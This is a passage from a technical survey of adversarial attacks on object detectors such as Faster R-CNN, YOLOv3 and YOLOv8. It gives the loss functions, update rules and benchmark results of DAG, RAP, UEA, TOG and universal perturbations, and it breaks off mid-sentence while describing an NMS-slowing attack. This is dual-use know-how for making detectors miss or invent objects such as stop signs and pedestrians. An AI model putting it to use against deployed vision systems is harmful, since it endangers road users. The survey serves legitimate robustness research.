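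Raising the NMS threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 leaves DAG with more closely spaced boxes to attack. Two boxes of equal size and width W, one shifted sideways by d, have an IoU of (W − d) / (W + d). At a threshold of 0.70, NMS deletes the weaker box if d is less than 0.18W. For a car 200 pixels wide, surviving boxes of that size that differ only by a sideways shift are therefore at least 35 pixels apart. At 0.90, they can be as little as 11 pixels apart. Any new box that the RPN proposes on the perturbed image is then likely to lie within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked, and the error carries over to the new box.

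Not all of the 3,000 are worth attacking. DAG keeps a proposal only if it meets two conditions:

- its IoU with the closest true object is greater than 0.1;
- its confidence score for that object's class is greater than 0.1.

If a proposal meets both conditions for several objects, it takes the label of the object it overlaps most. Both thresholds are low, so DAG also attacks boxes that cover only a corner of a car or that the detector would at first discard. Such a box can become the best one left after the attack has misled the detector on the better boxes. The rules also require the true boxes and labels, which Xie and colleagues took from the test set's annotations. An attacker without annotations could use the detector's output on the clean image instead.

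They tested DAG on the 4,952 images of the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, with four versions of Faster R-CNN. As a control, they shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation and averaged the results of three shuffles. The table gives the mAP in per cent, which is normally calculated at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on this benchmark.

| Backbone and training data | Clean | DAG | Shuffled DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
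| ZF, VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZF, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

Perturbations with their rows and columns shuffled lowered each detector's score by less than half a point. But shuffling also moves the changes off the objects they were computed for, so this control does not show that the fine pattern alone matters.

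For both backbones, the version with more training data scored higher on clean images and lower under attack. Xie and colleagues suggest that networks with more training data are often more sensitive to perturbations, though two pairs of detectors are weak evidence for a general rule.

Varying the NMS threshold on the ZF detectors isolated the effect of denser proposals. As the threshold rose, DAG attacked more proposals and the mAP after the attack fell. The attack also needed more iterations because it had more boxes to mislabel.

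Xie and colleagues also argue that detectors are harder to attack than semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel, because an image has far more possible boxes than pixels. Their iteration counts only partly support this. On average, the attack took 31.78 iterations against a segmentation network based on AlexNet, fewer than against either detector, but 54.02 against one based on VGG-16, more than against both.

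### RAP: damaging the proposals

DAG leaves the RPN working and makes the second stage mislabel the proposals it receives. *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) attacks the RPN directly. Many two-stage detectors use an RPN, so one attack could in principle work on all of them, whatever their second stage.

Lowering objectness is the obvious way to attack an RPN, but if all scores fall together, the RPN still passes on the same proposals. RAP therefore lowers objectness and also moves the boxes. It minimizes the sum of two losses:

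L_label = Σ_j z_j · log(s_j),

L_shape = Σ_j z_j · [ (Δx_j − τ)² + (Δy_j − τ)² + (Δw_j − τ)² + (Δh_j − τ)² ].

Here s_j is the objectness of proposal j, and Δx_j, Δy_j, Δw_j and Δh_j are the four offsets that the RPN predicts for its box. The factor z_j is 1 if the proposal has an IoU above 0.1 with some true object and an objectness above 0.4. Otherwise it is 0, and the proposal does not count. The target τ is 100,000, far larger than the offset of any real box.

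The attack can work even if no offset comes close to its target. If an anchor 128 pixels wide fits a car exactly, all its offsets should be zero. Raising Δx and Δw to 0.5 each moves the box 64 pixels to the right and widens it to 211 pixels. Its IoU with the car falls from 1 to 0.45, so it would no longer count as correct at a threshold of 0.5. The second stage can still correct the box, but only from features that cover part of the car and a good deal of road.

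Because τ is so large, the shape loss has a much larger gradient than the objectness loss. The derivative of (Δx − τ)² with respect to Δx is 2(Δx − τ), or about −200,000. The derivative of log(s) with respect to the raw objectness score is 1 − s, which is less than 0.6 for every proposal that counts. If the two losses have equal weight, as in Li and colleagues' formula, the shape loss almost completely determines the direction of each step. RAP would then be mainly an attack on box positions.

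The optimization resembles DAG's. At each iteration, RAP computes the gradient of the combined loss, rescales it to a Euclidean length of λ = 30 and subtracts it from the image. It stops when no proposal meets the two conditions for z_j = 1, when the image quality falls too low, or after 210 iterations. Li and colleagues measure quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which drops as the perturbation grows, and set the minimum at 30 decibels, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about 8 levels out of 255.

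This PSNR limit has no effect on images of ordinary size. The street photograph from the first section has 1000 × 600 × 3 = 1.8 million pixel values, so a step of length 30 changes them by a root mean square of 0.022 levels. Even if all 210 steps pointed in the same direction, the total would be 4.7 levels. Li and colleagues report that every run ended at the iteration limit with the PSNR still above 30 decibels, so no run had eliminated all the proposals it was attacking before then.

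Li and colleagues tested RAP on 3,000 randomly chosen images from the COCO 2014 validation set, with five backbones. They computed each perturbation on the RPN of the same detector they then tested. The table gives the mAP in per cent at two IoU thresholds.

| Backbone | Clean, IoU 0.5 | RAP, IoU 0.5 | Clean, IoU 0.7 | RAP, IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.2 | 5.1 | 47.3 | 3.1 |
| MobileNet | 47.1 | 11.0 | 32.6 | 6.1 |
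| ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 10.5 | 49.4 | 6.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 63.5 | 16.8 | 53.6 | 11.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.8 | 17.3 | 54.5 | 10.6 |

Random Gaussian noise, used as a control, lowered these scores by less than one point. RAP worked best on VGG-16, which kept 9% of its clean mAP at a threshold of 0.5, and less well on the two deepest networks, which kept about 26%. Every detector kept a smaller share at 0.7 than at 0.5. That fits an attack that displaces boxes, since a displaced box fails the stricter threshold first. The evidence is weak because other kinds of damage could have the same effect, and Li and colleagues did not test either loss on its own.

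The results also do not settle the disagreement in the previous section over whether lowering objectness works on Faster R-CNN, because RAP's shape loss may have caused most of the drop in accuracy. The RPN also shares its backbone with the second stage, so a perturbation computed on the RPN can corrupt the features that the second stage uses to assign labels. Some of the drop may therefore come from corrupted features rather than bad proposals.

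For comparison with DAG's results, the RAP results in the table above count as white-box, because computing the attack required the weights of the tested detector's own RPN. Li and colleagues present RAP as a black-box attack because it needs no knowledge of the second stage, and Nguyen and colleagues also list it as one.

Nguyen and colleagues describe two later attacks of the same kind. G-UAP uses one perturbation for all images to lower the foreground scores and raise the background scores, so that the RPN classifies objects as background. CAP does something similar to the region around an object, which deprives the detector of context.

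### UEA: training a network to produce the perturbation

DAG and RAP solve a new optimization problem for every image. Wei and colleagues wanted to attack video, but DAG took 9.3 seconds per image in their tests, and a few seconds of footage can contain a hundred frames. The alternative is to train a generator, a network that takes a clean image and outputs a perturbed one. The gradients through the detector, which are slow to compute, are then needed only during training.

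Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, had tried this on a Faster R-CNN that detects only faces. Their generator's loss adds the squared size of the perturbation to a penalty for every proposal that scores higher for "face" than for "background". (The printed formula swaps the two scores, which would reward detection.) At a confidence threshold of 0.7, the detector found 597 of 600 test faces in the clean images and 3 in the perturbed ones. The generator took 1.21 seconds to perturb 1,000 images, compared with 2.21 seconds for the fast gradient sign method, which needs a forward and backward pass through the detector for each image. Saving the perturbed images as JPEGs at 75% quality raised the share of faces detected from 0.5% to 5%.

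UEA extends the idea to the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC and adds an attack on the backbone. Wei and colleagues train the generator on four losses at once:

L = L_GAN + 0.05 · L_2 + L_DAG + L_feature.

L_GAN comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator trains against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell perturbed images from clean ones, and L_GAN rewards the generator when the discriminator classifies its images as clean. L_2 is the Euclidean distance between the clean and the perturbed image. L_DAG is Xie and colleagues' loss, computed on proposals that score at least 0.7.

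The feature loss is new:

L_feature = Σ_m w_m · ‖ A_m ∘ (X_m − R_m) ‖.

X_m is the feature map that layer m of the backbone computes from the perturbed image, and R_m is a map of random values, chosen once before training. The smaller the loss, the more the features of every image resemble the same random pattern. Wei and colleagues use two middle layers of VGG-16, conv3-3 and conv4-2, with weights w_m of 0.0001 and 0.0002. The weights are probably so small because a feature map holds hundreds of thousands of values or more, which makes the distance large.

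A_m is a map of attention weights, which concentrates the loss on objects. The symbol ∘ means multiplying each feature by the weight at its position. To find the weight of a pixel, UEA takes the 300 proposals with the highest scores, adds up the scores of those that cover the pixel and divides by 300. If 60 proposals with an average score of 0.8 cover a pixel on the car, its weight is 60 × 0.8 / 300 = 0.16. A pixel in the sky under three proposals with scores of 0.1 has a weight of 0.001, which is 160 times smaller. UEA then scales this map down to the size of each feature layer.

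Wei and colleagues trained the generator on the 5,011 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and got their best weights after six passes through them. On the 4,952 test images, UEA reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 from 0.70 to 0.05, as DAG did in their test. UEA took 0.01 seconds per image, about 930 times faster than DAG. On ImageNet VID, a collection of labelled video, UEA reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN run on every frame from 0.43 to 0.03.

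The speed comparison leaves out UEA's training. Its six epochs take about 30,000 passes through the detector, enough for DAG to attack 600 to 700 images at its average of 41 or 47 iterations per image. UEA must also train the generator and the discriminator. DAG therefore takes less computation for a handful of images, while UEA's generator is worth training for long videos or large collections, provided that they resemble its training images.

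The feature loss contributes little to UEA's white-box result on Faster R-CNN. When Wei and colleagues left it out and used only Xie and colleagues' DAG loss, the generator did about as well against that detector. The feature loss is useful for transfer, since it helped against SSD300, a single-stage detector that has the same backbone architecture but was not used in training.

### What UEA costs in visible distortion

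Wei and colleagues say their perturbations are always imperceptible, and support this with a few example images. Chow and colleagues measured the distortion from all three attacks on one Faster R-CNN, using the largest change to any pixel value and the structural similarity (SSIM). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and is 1 when they are identical.

| Attack | Largest change, in levels out of 255 | SSIM |
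|---|---|---|
| DAG | 6 | 0.999 |
| RAP | 21 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 87 | 0.652 |

By these figures, UEA's perturbations are easy to see, and their size follows from the attack's design. DAG takes small steps and stops as soon as it has mislabelled every proposal, so an easy image gets a faint perturbation. UEA's generator makes one pass over every image, with no check on whether a weaker perturbation would have been enough. It also has no hard limit on the change to a pixel. The L_2 loss discourages large changes, but training can still lead to them if they reduce the other losses by more than they increase the L_2 loss.

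Chow and colleagues' set-up may exaggerate the difference somewhat. Their version of UEA outputs 300 by 300 pixel images, which they had to enlarge to 600 by 600 for the detector. Enlarging blurs an image, and if they measured SSIM afterwards, the blur counts as distortion. Enlarging also weakened the attack. The detector's mAP under UEA was 18.07%, well above its mAP under DAG, RAP or Chow and colleagues' own attack. But blurring alone is unlikely to explain such a low SSIM, and the few pictures in Wei and colleagues' paper are weaker evidence than a measurement over a whole test set.

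Reported running times vary even more. Chow and colleagues measured 4 seconds per image for RAP and 8 for DAG, including detection. Wei and colleagues measured a similar 9.3 seconds for DAG. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation by Xu and colleagues in which RAP and DAG took from one minute to more than ten, and UEA took at most 0.05 seconds. Differences in hardware and stopping rules probably explain much of the variation. UEA is far faster in all the measurements once its generator is trained.

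### What each attack requires, and why YOLO is different

All three attacks need the detector's weights, at least while computing the perturbation or training the generator. Each also needs the RPN, but for a different purpose.

| | DAG | RAP | UEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs it attacks | second-stage class scores | RPN objectness and box offsets | second-stage class scores and backbone features |
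| Use of the RPN | supplies about 3,000 proposals | is the target of both losses | supplies proposals and attention weights |
| Work for a new image | up to 150 iterations | up to 210 iterations | one pass through the generator |

YOLOv3 has no RPN and no second stage, so none of the three attacks can be computed on it as published. DAG begins by raising an NMS threshold inside the detector, but YOLOv3 runs NMS only at the end. RAP lowers the scores and shifts the boxes of region proposals, which YOLOv3 never produces as a separate step. Once trained, UEA's generator could perturb an image for any detector, but two of its four training losses use proposals. Chow and colleagues accordingly list all three attacks as applicable only to two-stage detectors. Nguyen and colleagues list UEA under both one-stage and two-stage detectors, presumably because its perturbations transfer to SSD300.

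The losses of DAG and RAP are easier to adapt to YOLOv3 than their procedures. YOLOv3 predicts all the scores and offsets these losses use for each candidate box, except a background class score, which objectness would have to replace. Because YOLOv3's set of candidate boxes is fixed, DAG's main technique is unnecessary.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), Zhang and Wang ran versions of DAG and RAP on single-stage detectors. They kept the attacks' losses but replaced the original step rules with sign steps, using a budget of 8 levels out of 255. On PASCAL VOC, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, an ordinary YOLOv3 scored 0.1% mAP under DAG and 8.1% under RAP. SSD fell from 72.1% to 0.3% under DAG and 6.6% under RAP. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) similarly reports that 150 steps of DAG reduced SSD's mAP from 77.5% to 4.9%. So although the procedures of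 DAG and RAP depend on Faster R-CNN, the weakness they exploit is not specific to it.

Zhang and Wang also offer an explanation for why DAG can ruin a detector by attacking class scores alone. Classification and localization share a backbone, so damage to its features affects both tasks. They took one PGD step on SSD using only the classification loss, and then one using only the localization loss. Each step lowered both the accuracy of the class labels and the average IoU of the boxes. Full attacks at a budget of 8 reduced SSD's mAP to 1.5% with the classification loss alone and to 0.0% with the localization loss alone.

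These results count against the later argument in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* that a perturbation computed from one of these losses is unlikely to damage both tasks. The argument has some support, because Zhang and Wang found that the gradients of the two losses point in partly different directions, so attacking one is not the most efficient way to damage the other. But the gradients overlapped enough that attacking either loss disabled SSD.

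The more recent *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) attacks Faster R-CNN using the detector's own four training losses, without a special set of proposals. It uses the RPN's objectness loss and the second stage's class loss together to make objects vanish, only the class loss to mislabel them, and all four losses to cause untargeted errors.

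## Attacks on YOLO through its training loss

Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG) needs only a training loss, which every trained detector has, whereas DAG, RAP and UEA all need an RPN. Chow, Liu and colleagues introduced it for YOLOv3 and SSD in *TOG* (2020) and extended it to Faster R-CNN in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*.

During training, the loss compares the detector's output with a correct list of objects. An attacker can supply a false or empty list instead and run PGD on the pixels to move the output toward or away from that list.

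### Four attacks on one loss

Chow and colleagues define four updates. O lists the objects in the image, ∅ is an empty list, and O* contains the same objects with false labels.

- Untargeted: x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x^t, O)) )
- Vanishing: x^(t+1) = Π( x^t − α · sign(∇ₓ L_obj(x^t, ∅)) )
- Fabrication: x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L_obj(x^t, ∅)) )
- Mislabelling: x^(t+1) = Π( x^t − α · sign(∇ₓ L(x^t, O*)) )

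The untargeted attack raises the full loss, so any kind of error counts toward its goal. The vanishing attack brings the output closer to an empty list, and the fabrication attack pushes it further from one. The mislabelling attack adjusts the image to bring the output closer to the false labels.

In YOLOv3, the objectness loss has one term per candidate box. A box with objectness C contributes −log C if the training procedure matched it to an object. Otherwise it contributes −log(1 − C), times a fixed weight. Each class score of a matched box has a log loss of the same kind. If a score s = σ(z) has the target t, which is 1 or 0, the derivative of its loss with respect to the raw score z is

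s − t.

The further a score is from its target, the more it counts in the gradient.

Suppose YOLOv3 gives a stop sign scores of 0.95 for "stop sign" and 0.02 for "umbrella", and the false list labels it "umbrella". The derivatives are 0.95 and −0.98, nearly equal in size, so descending the loss lowers the first score and raises the second. The attack needs both changes, because YOLOv3 scores each class independently and could otherwise report both labels. The false list still gives the sign's true position, so the box and objectness terms keep the box in place.

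Chow and colleagues used as false labels either the wrong class that scored highest on the clean image or the class that scored lowest. With the lowest-scoring class, fewer than 80% of objects received the intended label, but nearly all received a wrong one. On PASCAL VOC, the mislabelling attack reduced the mAP of a YOLOv3 with a Darknet-53 backbone from 83.43% to 3.15% with the highest-scoring wrong labels and to 2.80% with the lowest-scoring ones. The number of reported boxes hardly changed.

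The two TOG papers define vanishing differently, but the definitions are equivalent for YOLOv3. The first paper descends the full loss, not just the objectness loss, with an empty list of objects. No box then has a match, so the box and class terms drop out and only −log(1 − C) remains for every candidate. The fixed weight on this term does not affect the sign of the gradient. The measured results agree, with the same YOLOv3 falling to 0.31% mAP in the first paper and 0.32% in the second.

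The definitions of fabrication do differ. Chow and colleagues first raised the full loss relative to the detector's own clean output, which is almost the same as their later untargeted attack. That reduced YOLOv3's mAP to 1.41%, while raising only the objectness loss against an empty list reduced it to 0.25%.

### One vanishing step on a YOLOv3 cell

On COCO, the middle cell of YOLOv3's coarsest grid outputs three boxes of 85 numbers each. The vanishing attack's loss uses only the objectness score from each box. A score s adds −log(1 − s) to the loss, so scores of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.02 add 2.30, 0.36 and 0.02, for a total of 2.68.

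The attack can ignore the 80 class scores because YOLOv3 multiplies objectness by the class score to get a box's confidence. If objectness falls to 0.10, even a class score of 0.99 gives a confidence of about 0.10, so a threshold of 0.5 removes the box.

Now take one pixel value and suppose that raising it by one level changes the three raw objectness scores by 0.004, −0.006 and 0.010. The target is zero for all three boxes, so the derivative of the loss with respect to this pixel value is

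0.90 × 0.004 + 0.30 × (−0.006) + 0.02 × 0.010 = 0.0020.

The sum is positive, which means that raising the pixel value would raise the loss, so the attack lowers the pixel value. The second box's contribution alone would call for the opposite change, but the first box's contribution is larger. A full attack sums over all 10,647 candidate boxes, though most of them hardly depend on this pixel.

Chow and colleagues ran ten steps from the clean image, with a step size α of 0.008 and a budget ε of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are about 2 and 8 levels out of 255. If the derivative is positive at first, a pixel value of 100 falls to 98 in the first step. While the derivative stays positive, the value continues down to 92 after four steps, and the projection holds it there. If the derivative then turns negative at the seventh step, the value rises and is back at 100 after the tenth.

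Ten steps of 2 levels add up to 20, so a pixel's change can reach the limit of the budget and later steps can still reverse it. Cilloni and colleagues instead divide the budget by the number of steps, so a pixel reaches the limit only if every step changes it in the same direction. This may be one reason their plain PGD left Faster R-CNN with 38.8% mAP. It may also explain why, in their tests with small budgets, attacks with more than five steps did worse than attacks with fewer.

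The log loss also corrects a flaw of the plain sum of scores. For the three stop sign candidates from the second section, with scores of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.61, a plain sum gives 57% of the total push to the lowest-scoring candidate. The log loss pushes on each candidate's raw score in proportion to its final score, so the shares become 38%, 37% and 25%. It also reduces the relative influence of background boxes. If the other 10,644 candidates each score 0.001, their combined push is about 4 times that of the three candidates on the sign, compared with about 25 times in a plain sum.

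As the vanishing attack lowers a box's objectness, the gradient from that box shrinks, and boxes that still score high contribute more of the total. In the fabrication attack, a box with an objectness of 0.02 starts with a gradient of only 0.02, but the gradient grows as the objectness rises. The attack therefore probably builds its false objects from boxes that already had some objectness in the clean image.

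### How the matching rule changes the gradient

The untargeted attack uses the true list of objects, so its gradient depends on which boxes the detector matches to them. The table shows the push on each of the three stop sign candidates, assuming the scores are objectness scores and the best candidate is the match. It omits the fixed weight on background boxes.

| Attack and matching rule | Box at 0.92 | Box at 0.88 | Box at 0.61 |
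|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing, any rule | down 0.92 | down 0.88 | down 0.61 |
| Untargeted, one match, others count as background | down 0.08 | up 0.88 | up 0.61 |
| Untargeted, one match, close copies ignored | down 0.08 | none | none |
| Untargeted, all three matched | down 0.08 | down 0.12 | down 0.39 |

The second row follows the loss formula in the first TOG paper, which treats every unmatched box as background. The third row follows YOLOv3's actual training rule, which ignores close copies. The fourth row corresponds to detectors that match several boxes to each object.

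By this calculation, raising the training loss is a poor way to hide an object. A detection at 0.92 is already close to its target of 1, so its objectness term has little gradient. Under the rule in the second row, the attack strengthens the duplicates. Untargeted TOG can still succeed by making the matched box's label and position wrong or by raising the objectness of background boxes. Chow and colleagues show four example images for Faster R-CNN, and the attack caused false detections in three and made both cats disappear in the fourth.

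YOLOv10's two output branches follow different matching rules. An attacker who raises the whole training loss therefore combines gradients like those in the second and fourth rows, which partly oppose each other. The one-to-many branch does not run at test time, so its gradient helps the attack only to the extent that the two branches share features. With an empty list there is nothing to match, and the gradients from both branches point the same way.

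### The same code on Faster R-CNN

The TOG attack code computes the detector's loss, differentiates it with respect to the pixels, takes a step based on the sign of the gradient and clips the result. It does not use anchors, proposals or grids directly, so attacking Faster R-CNN instead of YOLOv3 only requires swapping the detector and its loss function.

During training, Faster R-CNN computes the RPN's loss on a random sample of 256 anchors, while a 600 by 600 pixel image has about 12,000. Unless the attacker turns sampling off, the gradient of that loss at each step comes from only about 2% of the anchors. The attack can still reach most of the image over ten steps, because each step draws a new sample and neighbouring anchors share features.

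The vanishing attack reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 67.37% to 0.14%, while fabrication reduced it to 1.24% and mislabelling to 2.14% and 1.44%. This result is relevant to the dispute over whether lowering objectness works against Faster R-CNN. If L_obj covers only the RPN here, as it does in Chow and colleagues' account of RAP, then attacking objectness across the whole image works extremely well, though the same may not be true of a small patch. As with RAP, corrupted features in the shared backbone may account for part of the drop.

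More recent papers use this kind of attack as a routine test. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) includes the fast gradient sign method and PGD in a benchmark for almost all prominent detector designs. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) applied ten steps of PGD to 500 COCO images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice TOG's. The attack reduced the mAP of a detector labelled FastRCNN-ResNet50 from 33.51% to 0.02%.

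TOG's design suggests that it is general, but this is less clear for detectors built on transformers. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) groups TOG with DAG, RAP and UEA as attacks on proposals, anchors or objectness, and argues that transformer detectors expose none of these. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin et al., 2025), co-authored by Ling Liu, one of TOG's developers, likewise describes earlier attacks as either limited to convolutional detectors or weak against transformers. The grouping in *Corrupting Attention* is too broad for untargeted TOG, which can run on any detector with a differentiable training loss, though the attack may not be strong.

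### One perturbation for every image

The four updates start afresh for each image. Chow and colleagues also trained a universal perturbation η, a single pattern that makes objects vanish from any image. The training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an image x from the training set and add the current pattern to it.
2. Compute a small change Δη that brings the detector's output on x + η closer to an empty list.
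3. Add Δη to η.
4. Clip every entry of η to between −ε and ε.

Training stops once a set share of the objects in the training images has vanished, or after a maximum number of passes through the images. Chow and colleagues used 12,800 images, up to 50 passes and the same limit of 0.031, but a learning rate of only 0.0001. If an entry can change by at most that much per image, it needs at least 310 images that push it the same way to get from zero to the limit. Changes that help on only a few images mostly cancel out.

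On the PASCAL VOC test set, the pattern reduced the mAP of YOLOv3 with a Darknet-53 backbone from 83.43% to 14.16%. YOLOv3 with a smaller MobileNet backbone fell from 72.51% to 20.44%. SSD512 fell the least, from 79.83% to 46.17%. Vanishing perturbations made separately for each image had reduced these three detectors to 0.31%, 0.58% and 9.90%, respectively.

For the MobileNet version, training the universal pattern took 8 hours, and adding it to an image then took 0.00136 seconds. The per-image vanishing attack took 0.37 seconds. The universal pattern therefore saves time overall only after about 78,000 images, but an attacker working on live video may care more about the delay per frame.

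Chow and colleagues call the universal attack black-box because applying the pattern requires no access to the detector. However, training the pattern does require access, and they tested each pattern on new images but with the same detector they had trained it on. These results therefore belong with the white-box ones.

### Speed bought with distortion

Chow and colleagues compared untargeted TOG with DAG, RAP and UEA on one Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, using the whole PASCAL VOC test set. The times include detection. The similarity given for TOG is its lowest across all the detectors they attacked with it.

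| Attack | mAP (%) | Seconds per image | Largest change, in levels out of 255 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.37 | 0.14 | 0 | 1 |
| TOG | 2.64 | 1.68 | 8 | at least 0.862 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 | 6 | 0.999 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 4.04 | 21 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 0.17 | 87 | 0.652 |

TOG is almost five times as fast as DAG, mainly because it takes fewer steps. Excluding detection time, each of TOG's ten steps takes about 0.15 seconds. DAG averaged 41 steps in Xie and colleagues' test with this backbone. If it needed the same number here, each step took about 0.19 seconds, even though DAG attacks some 3,000 proposals.

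TOG's drawback is that it distorts the image more than DAG does. Unlike DAG's step, TOG's sign step moves almost every pixel value by the full 2 levels. TOG changed 98% of the pixels and DAG 49%, and the Euclidean length of TOG's perturbation was roughly 30 times that of DAG's. The largest change alone doesn't show this difference, since TOG's limit of 8 levels is close to DAG's 6. RAP has a larger maximum than either, but its SSIM is still 0.994 because few of its changes are that large.

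Chow and colleagues call TOG the most powerful of the four. The table only weakly supports this, because TOG and DAG differ by less than one point of mAP and TOG was allowed far more distortion. A fairer test would give both attacks the same distortion or the same time. TOG's strength also depends on the implementation. A version by Nguyen and colleagues with a budget of 10/255 cut mAP by only 56% on Faster R-CNN and 60% on YOLOv3.

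In Chow and colleagues' own tests, TOG did even more damage to single-stage detectors than to Faster R-CNN.

| Detector and dataset | Clean mAP (%) | Untargeted TOG | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53, VOC | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet, VOC | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| SSD300, VOC | 76.11 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53, COCO | 54.16 | 3.52 | 1.02 |

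All these figures apply to the detector and image size for which TOG computed the perturbation. The perturbation is usually much less effective on other detectors or at other image sizes.

### YOLO versions without an objectness score

The vanishing update above lowers L_obj, the objectness term, which some newer YOLO versions do not have. The version number alone does not show whether a model has this term. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) includes it in YOLOv5's loss, but Ultralytics later gave older models a new output head without it. *TACO* (2024), an attack that computes camouflage for trucks, describes this head and used it in YOLOv3u and YOLOv5Xu. TOG's results for YOLOv3 therefore do not necessarily apply to YOLOv3u.

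On such a model, an attack has to lower the class scores, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as standing in for objectness. TOG's first definition of vanishing, the full loss with an empty list, still works in principle. Every class score of every box then has the target 0, and the loss becomes

Σ_i Σ_c −log(1 − p_{i,c}),

where p_{i,c} is the score of box i for class c. Each raw score again gets a push equal to the score itself. For a 416 by 416 pixel image and 80 classes, an anchor-free model has 3,549 × 80 = 283,920 such terms, compared with YOLOv3's 10,647 objectness terms. Nearly all of them are close to zero, and the selective sum of Cilloni and colleagues avoids spending the budget on them.

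Lowering only the correct class's score is risky because the detector may still report the object under another label. Suppose a box on a truck scores 0.85 for "truck" and 0.20 for "bus". In YOLOv3, cutting the box's objectness to 0.10 suppresses both labels. In a detector without an objectness score, lowering only the "truck" score does not prevent the "bus" score from rising. *TACO* describes a related failure, in which the detector missed the truck but reported false objects in the patterns on its surface. Its final loss lowers the confidence of any object detected over the truck's area and adds an IoU term to misplace the remaining boxes.

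*ALLUDE* (2026), a system for testing attacks in simulated scenes, attacks the small version of YOLO11 more narrowly, applying a log loss only to the class scores of the best box. This resembles the maximum loss from the second section, which also ignores near-copies of the selected box.

The missing objectness score matters less for fabrication. The attacker raises class scores instead, and one high class score is enough for the detector to report a box.

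### White-box results on YOLOv8 and later

Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, tested a relative of untargeted TOG on all five sizes of YOLOv8. Their update is

x^(t+1) = x^t + λ · ∇ₓL(x^t) · M(x^t),

where λ is the step size and M is a mask that adds up the boxes the detector currently reports. The mask is zero outside these boxes, so the background stays unchanged, and a pixel inside two boxes gets double weight. Unlike TOG, the attack keeps the size of the gradient instead of taking its sign. Pham and colleagues write L with an objectness term, but YOLOv8 has none, so there the attack presumably raises the class and box losses.

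The attack does not limit how much each pixel can change. It stops when the detector no longer outputs any boxes, when it reaches a chosen success rate or distortion, or after a maximum number of steps. The distortion is one minus the normalized cross-correlation, a measure of how closely the pixel values of two images vary together.

On the COCO 2017 validation set, with a confidence threshold of 0.50, the attack brought every detector close to zero mAP.

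| Detector | Clean mAP | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (smallest) | 25.04 | 0.06 |
| YOLOv8s | 33.26 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8m | 36.98 | 0.02 |
| YOLOv8l | 38.94 | 0.02 |
| YOLOv8x (largest) | 40.02 | 0.05 |
| Faster R-CNN | 27.90 | 0.10 |

Lacking an objectness score and anchors did not protect YOLOv8 from the attack. However, the high threshold makes the attack look more effective than it is, because a box disappears as soon as its score drops below 0.50. After 90 steps on one example image, the detector reported no boxes at that threshold, but it still reported boxes at 0.25, though they were inaccurate.

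Larger models took more steps and more distortion to attack. For a photograph of a bear, the correlation between the clean and perturbed images fell from 0.9996 for YOLOv8n to 0.9436 for YOLOv8x, and the change became easier to see. Overlapping objects were also harder to attack, and an image of a person with an orange inside the person's box took about 580 steps. Such an image would probably still produce detections after roughly 120 steps, which Pham and colleagues consider a good compromise. These results show that an attacker with the weights can disable YOLOv8, but not that a budget of 8/255 and ten steps would be enough.

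Some 2026 measurements cover newer YOLO versions, but they test patches. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a patch computed on YOLOv9 reduced that detector to 6.95% mAP on INRIA, a collection of photographs of people. The detector's own output on the clean images is counted as 100%, so this score is not comparable with the COCO scores above.

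## Attacks on the removal of duplicate boxes

TOG's fabrication attack raises the objectness of candidate boxes, but NMS still deletes any false box that overlaps a higher-scoring one too much. An attacker who also controls the size of the boxes can prevent these deletions. The same method can slow the detector, because NMS compares each box it keeps with every remaining lower-scoring box.

### Four boxes that NMS keeps

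Suppose four false boxes of 100 by 100 pixels lie in a row, with centres 30 pixels apart and scores that fall from left to right. Neighbouring boxes have an IoU of 70/130 = 0.54, and boxes two places apart have an IoU of 40/160 = 0.25. With a threshold of 0.45, NMS keeps the first box and removes the second, then keeps the third and removes the fourth. The detector reports two boxes after four comparisons.

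If each box now shrinks to 20 by 20 pixels around the same centre, no two boxes overlap, so the detector reports all four after 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 comparisons. For N boxes without overlap, NMS makes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. The boxes around two real objects side by side also have an IoU of zero, so overlap alone cannot be used to distinguish the false boxes from real ones.

### Daedalus: confident boxes that are too small to overlap

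*Daedalus* compares three losses for producing such boxes on YOLOv3. All three raise each box's confidence towards 1. The first also lowers the average IoU over all pairs of boxes, but 10,647 candidates form up to 57 million pairs. The second shrinks the boxes and pushes their centres apart, which still requires a calculation for every pair. The third only shrinks them:

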